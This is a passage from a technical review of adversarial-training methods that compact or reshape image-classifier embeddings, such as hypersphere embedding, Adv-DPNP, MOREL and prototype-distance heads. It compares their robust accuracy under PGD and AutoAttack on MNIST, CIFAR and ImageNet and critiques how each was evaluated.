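If d_b is less than about 11 times d_w, the formula gives a positive value, and shrinking all the embeddings lowers it. If d_b is larger than that, the value is negative, and expanding all the embeddings lowers it without limit. The formula can therefore favour either shrinkage or unlimited expansion, depending on how tight the classes already are. Bui and colleagues keep the cross-entropy on clean and attacked images, which penalises trivial collapse.

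The method also penalises the difference between the predicted probabilities for a clean image and its attacked copy, and in some experiments it penalises uncertain predictions. The aim is for decision boundaries to run through the gaps between clusters.

On MNIST, Bui and colleagues added the parts of their loss to adversarial training one at a time. They trained with a perturbation budget of 0.3 and tested against 40-step PGD at 0.325. Accuracy under attack was 88.1% with ordinary adversarial training, and rose to 91.4% with the local term, 94.5% with the global term and 95.0% with the remaining penalties. Nearly all of the gain came from the local and global terms, which are the two that enforce compactness. Clean accuracy stayed above 99%.

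The gain on CIFAR-10 depended on the network. The table shows accuracy in per cent at a perturbation budget of 0.031, just under 8/255. Untargeted PGD took 20 steps. The multi-targeted version tried to push each image toward every class and counted the attack as successful if any attempt worked.

| Network | Training | Clean | Untargeted | Multi-targeted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small convolutional | PGD | 67.86 | 33.12 | 18.73 |
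| Small convolutional | PGD with all terms | 69.09 | 37.67 | 22.58 |
| ResNet | PGD | 78.84 | 44.08 | 41.20 |
| ResNet | PGD with all terms | 78.43 | 44.72 | 41.43 |

The residual network improves by 0.6 points under the untargeted attack and 0.2 under the multi-targeted one. This small gain may not come from compactness, because the complete method also includes the penalty on differences in probability. The same network improved by about 2.6 points under both attacks when the method was added to TRADES, but that baseline was unusually weak, at 35.05% under the multi-targeted attack. Bui and colleagues did not run AutoAttack. A stronger test would help, because switching to the multi-targeted attack cut the small network's baseline accuracy almost in half.

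### Hypersphere embedding

Pang, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Boosting Adversarial Training with Hypersphere Embedding*, change the head instead of adding a distance penalty. They scale every embedding and every weight vector to length 1, so each logit depends only on the angle θ_k between the embedding and the weight vector of class k. During training they also subtract a margin m from the true class's cosine:

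true class: s · (cos θ_y − m)

other classes: s · cos θ_k

Typical settings are s = 15 and m = 0.2. The true class must lead by an extra 0.2 to reach the same loss, so cross-entropy on attacked images keeps turning their embeddings toward the true class's weight vector.

The head of Dynamic Feature Aggregation also uses cosines, but without a scale factor. A scale factor of s = 15 turns the true class's lead of 1 in cosine into a lead of 15 in logit, which is large enough for a confident prediction and small enough to leave the cross-entropy with a usable gradient.

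In *A Study on Adversarial Robustness of Discriminative Prototypical Learning*, Zarei Sabzevar, Mohammadzadeh and colleagues (2025) retrained hypersphere embedding and several other methods with the same 18-layer residual network, schedule and ten-step PGD attack. On CIFAR-10, hypersphere embedding scored 47.29% under AutoAttack, slightly below the 48.20% of PGD training, and lost 3.5 points of clean accuracy. On CIFAR-100, it had the highest robust accuracy of the methods compared, 25.73% against 24.98% for PGD training. Whether hypersphere embedding improves robustness over PGD training therefore depends on the dataset, at least with these settings.

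### Adv-DPNP

The comparison was a test of Zarei Sabzevar and colleagues' own method, Adv-DPNP, short for adversarial deep positive-negative prototypes. It uses one learned vector c_k, the prototype, both as the centre of class k and as its weight vector in the head. The loss has four parts:

- Cross-entropy on clean and attacked images.
- An attraction term, (λ/2) ‖z − c_y‖², on the embeddings of both kinds of image.
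- A repulsion term that pushes each prototype away from its nearest rival, most strongly when the two are close.
- The TRADES penalty on differences between clean and attacked predictions.

Training rescales the prototypes to length 40 at the start of every epoch, so the repulsion cannot drive them apart indefinitely. On CIFAR-10, the angle between each prototype and its nearest neighbour averaged 95.3 degrees, close to the 96.4 degrees of a simplex, even though the arrangement was not fixed beforehand.

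The classification and attraction losses on attacked images update the encoder but not the prototypes. Otherwise, training could bring an attacked embedding and its prototype closer together by moving the prototype toward the embedding. Na and colleagues stopped the gradient through the clean embedding for a similar reason.

Zarei Sabzevar and colleagues also measured the ratio of the spread within classes to the separation between them, on clean test images and under 20-step PGD. Lower ratios mean tighter classes. The accuracies are in per cent.

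| Training | Clean accuracy | AutoAttack | Spread, clean | Spread, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.39 | 0.00 | 0.029 | 0.597 |
| PGD | 83.78 | 48.20 | 0.082 | 0.161 |
| Hypersphere embedding | 80.28 | 47.29 | 0.139 | 0.271 |
| TRADES | 81.38 | 49.00 | 0.156 | 0.254 |
| MART | 79.60 | 48.18 | 0.099 | 0.189 |
| Adv-DPNP | 84.63 | 49.18 | 0.059 | 0.084 |

The ordinary network has the tightest clean classes and no robustness, in line with the neural-collapse experiments. Spread under attack is more informative because it separates the ordinary network from the five robust ones, but it predicts little about differences in robustness among those five. Adv-DPNP is three times as compact under attack as TRADES but only 0.18 points more robust. On CIFAR-100, Adv-DPNP is again the most compact robust network under attack, but its accuracy under AutoAttack is 25.39%, below the 25.73%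 of hypersphere embedding.

The clearer benefit is in clean accuracy, where Adv-DPNP leads TRADES by 3.3 points on CIFAR-10 and by 1.8 on CIFAR-100. The comparison does not show which part of the loss produces this gain, because Adv-DPNP includes both the cross-entropy on attacked images used in PGD training and the consistency penalty used in TRADES, and no run combines these two without the prototypes.

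There is little sign of gradient masking. Raising the number of PGD steps from 20 to 500 lowered accuracy only from 53.3% to 52.5%, and attacking the complete training loss reduced accuracy by almost the same amount as attacking the cross-entropy alone. AutoAttack reduced accuracy further, to 49.18%, so that is the figure to use.

### MOREL and contrastive losses

*MOREL* (Hotegni and Peitz, 2024) pulls embeddings together in a separate space. A linear layer reduces each embedding to 128 numbers, and an attention module then mixes information between images of the same class. One loss increases the cosine similarity between a clean image and its adversarial copy, while a contrastive loss pulls images of the same class together and pushes different classes apart. The usual classification head still takes the original embedding as input and is trained with TRADES or MART. The extra modules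 are discarded after training, so the deployed network is the same size as one trained without them.

This design weakens the link between the loss and the feature margin. The loss compresses the 128 numbers, but the decision boundary lies in the original 640-dimensional space, and the linear layer ignores at least 512 of those dimensions. The attention module can also make the vectors of a class more alike without changing the encoder.

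The settings further limit the role of class compactness. The alignment and contrastive losses together have a weight of 0.1, against 0.9 for TRADES or MART. Within that 0.1, the contrastive loss has a weight of only 0.00001, so its overall weight is about one millionth. Each batch contains eight images, so about three quarters of CIFAR-100 batches have no two images of the same class. Any benefit is much more likely to come from aligning clean images with their attacked copies than from drawing images of the same class together.

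On CIFAR-10, with a wide residual network, the best MART checkpoint had 57.27% accuracy under 20-step PGD, and MOREL raised this to 57.56%. Under a ten-step Carlini-Wagner attack, accuracy rose from 47.26% to 47.86%. The difference under PGD was larger at the end of training, when MOREL had 56.59% accuracy and MART had 52.91%, so MOREL may reduce the loss of robustness late in adversarial training. Training settings could also explain the difference, since the baselines kept their designers' settings while MOREL used its own batch size and learning rate.

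The CIFAR-100 results are mixed. MOREL with MART had higher clean accuracy than TRADES (61.61% vs. 58.41%), but the best TRADES checkpoint was more robust, averaging 29.74% accuracy across four attacks, compared with 28.93% for MOREL with MART. Hotegni and Peitz did not test any of the networks with AutoAttack.

Contrastive losses on attacked images have spread to related problems. Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) use one in *Mind Your Margin and Boundary* to build small synthetic training sets that produce robust networks. They object to an earlier approach that only matched each class's mean embedding before and after an attack, because the mean can stay the same while individual embeddings move. For example, if an attack moves half of the cat embeddings ten units one way and the other half ten units the opposite way, the mean doesn't change and the matching loss is zero, even if every one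 has crossed a decision boundary. A loss on individual pairs penalises both movements.

### Distance-based heads

The methods above reshape the embeddings during training, whereas Wang asks how much a different head can add to a network that is already robust. The simplest such head uses distances to class prototypes instead of the usual inner products. On a strong CIFAR-100 network, it raised accuracy by 4.6 points under APGD-CE, AutoAttack's cross-entropy attack. It failed on ImageNet, which Wang attributes to the difficulty of telling 1,000 classes apart by distance.

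The CIFAR-100 gain is hard to interpret because it was measured only with a cross-entropy attack. On the adversarially trained Max-Mahalanobis network, which also scores classes by distance, that attack overestimated robustness by almost 14 points.

Wang therefore proposes a hybrid method. It uses the original head to assign each image in a batch to a class, then averages the embeddings in each class to get temporary prototypes. A linear layer blends these with long-term class averages from the training data, and the method predicts the class with the nearest blended prototype. The encoder stays frozen, so only the classifier needs adversarial fine-tuning, for one or two epochs.

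| Dataset and network | Clean before (%) | Clean after (%) | Attacked before (%) | Attacked after (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, Bartoldson and colleagues | 93.7 | 91.9 | 74.1 | 76.4 |
| CIFAR-10, Jia and colleagues | 85.3 | 82.8 | 58.0 | 63.6 |
| CIFAR-100, best network tested | 73.6 | 73.6 | 42.7 | 43.1 |
| ImageNet, best network tested | 78.5 | 78.0 | 58.3 | 60.6 |

The ImageNet budget is 4/255, and the others are 8/255. In an ablation on the ImageNet network, using distance-based decisions without the long-term averages or the blending layer lowered robust accuracy to 55.1%. Replacing distances with inner products in the hybrid gave 55.3%, so both the prototypes and the distances seem to matter.

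The hybrid is difficult to attack fairly because its temporary prototypes depend on discrete class assignments. A tiny change to an image can alter the prototypes abruptly and make gradients misleading. Wang acknowledges this and generates attacks on two substitutes, the original head and a smooth version of the hybrid, then tests the resulting images on the real hybrid. The black-box Square Attack runs on the hybrid directly. Images that fool a substitute need not fool the hybrid, so this procedure may miss adversarial examples that a better-adapted attack would find.

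The tests also use a reduced version of AutoAttack, with 40 steps instead of 100 and no FAB attack. They cover only a quarter of the CIFAR test images, so the 0.4-point gain on CIFAR-100 amounts to ten images. Wang estimates that the reduced attack raises all the scores by about half a point, but the estimate comes from networks with ordinary heads and may be too low for the hybrid.

### What the leading models use

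The most robust networks on RobustBench, the public leaderboard, depend little on compactness losses. In Wang's 2026 list of its rankings, Bartoldson and colleagues are first on CIFAR-10 with a 94-layer wide residual network that took more than 10²¹ arithmetic operations to train. They achieved this by studying how robustness grows with model size, training time and the quality of generated images. The leader on CIFAR-100 comes from *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training* (2023) and owes its gain to better synthetic training images. The leader on ImageNet is a large vision transformer that learned to reconstruct partly hidden images before its robust training.

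Some highly ranked models change the loss. The network by Cui and colleagues, ranked ninth on CIFAR-10 and fourth on CIFAR-100, uses a modified TRADES penalty. The penalty brings the outputs for clean and attacked images closer together, as local compactness does for embeddings, but it doesn't use class centres.

MeanSparse, sixth on ImageNet, comes closest to compressing features. After training, it replaces feature values near their average with that average, which blocks small variations that an attacker could exploit. It averages over all images regardless of class, so it does not gather each class around its own centre. It raised the accuracy of Bartoldson and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network under AutoAttack from 73.71% to 75.28%, the highest figure in Bunzel's comparison.
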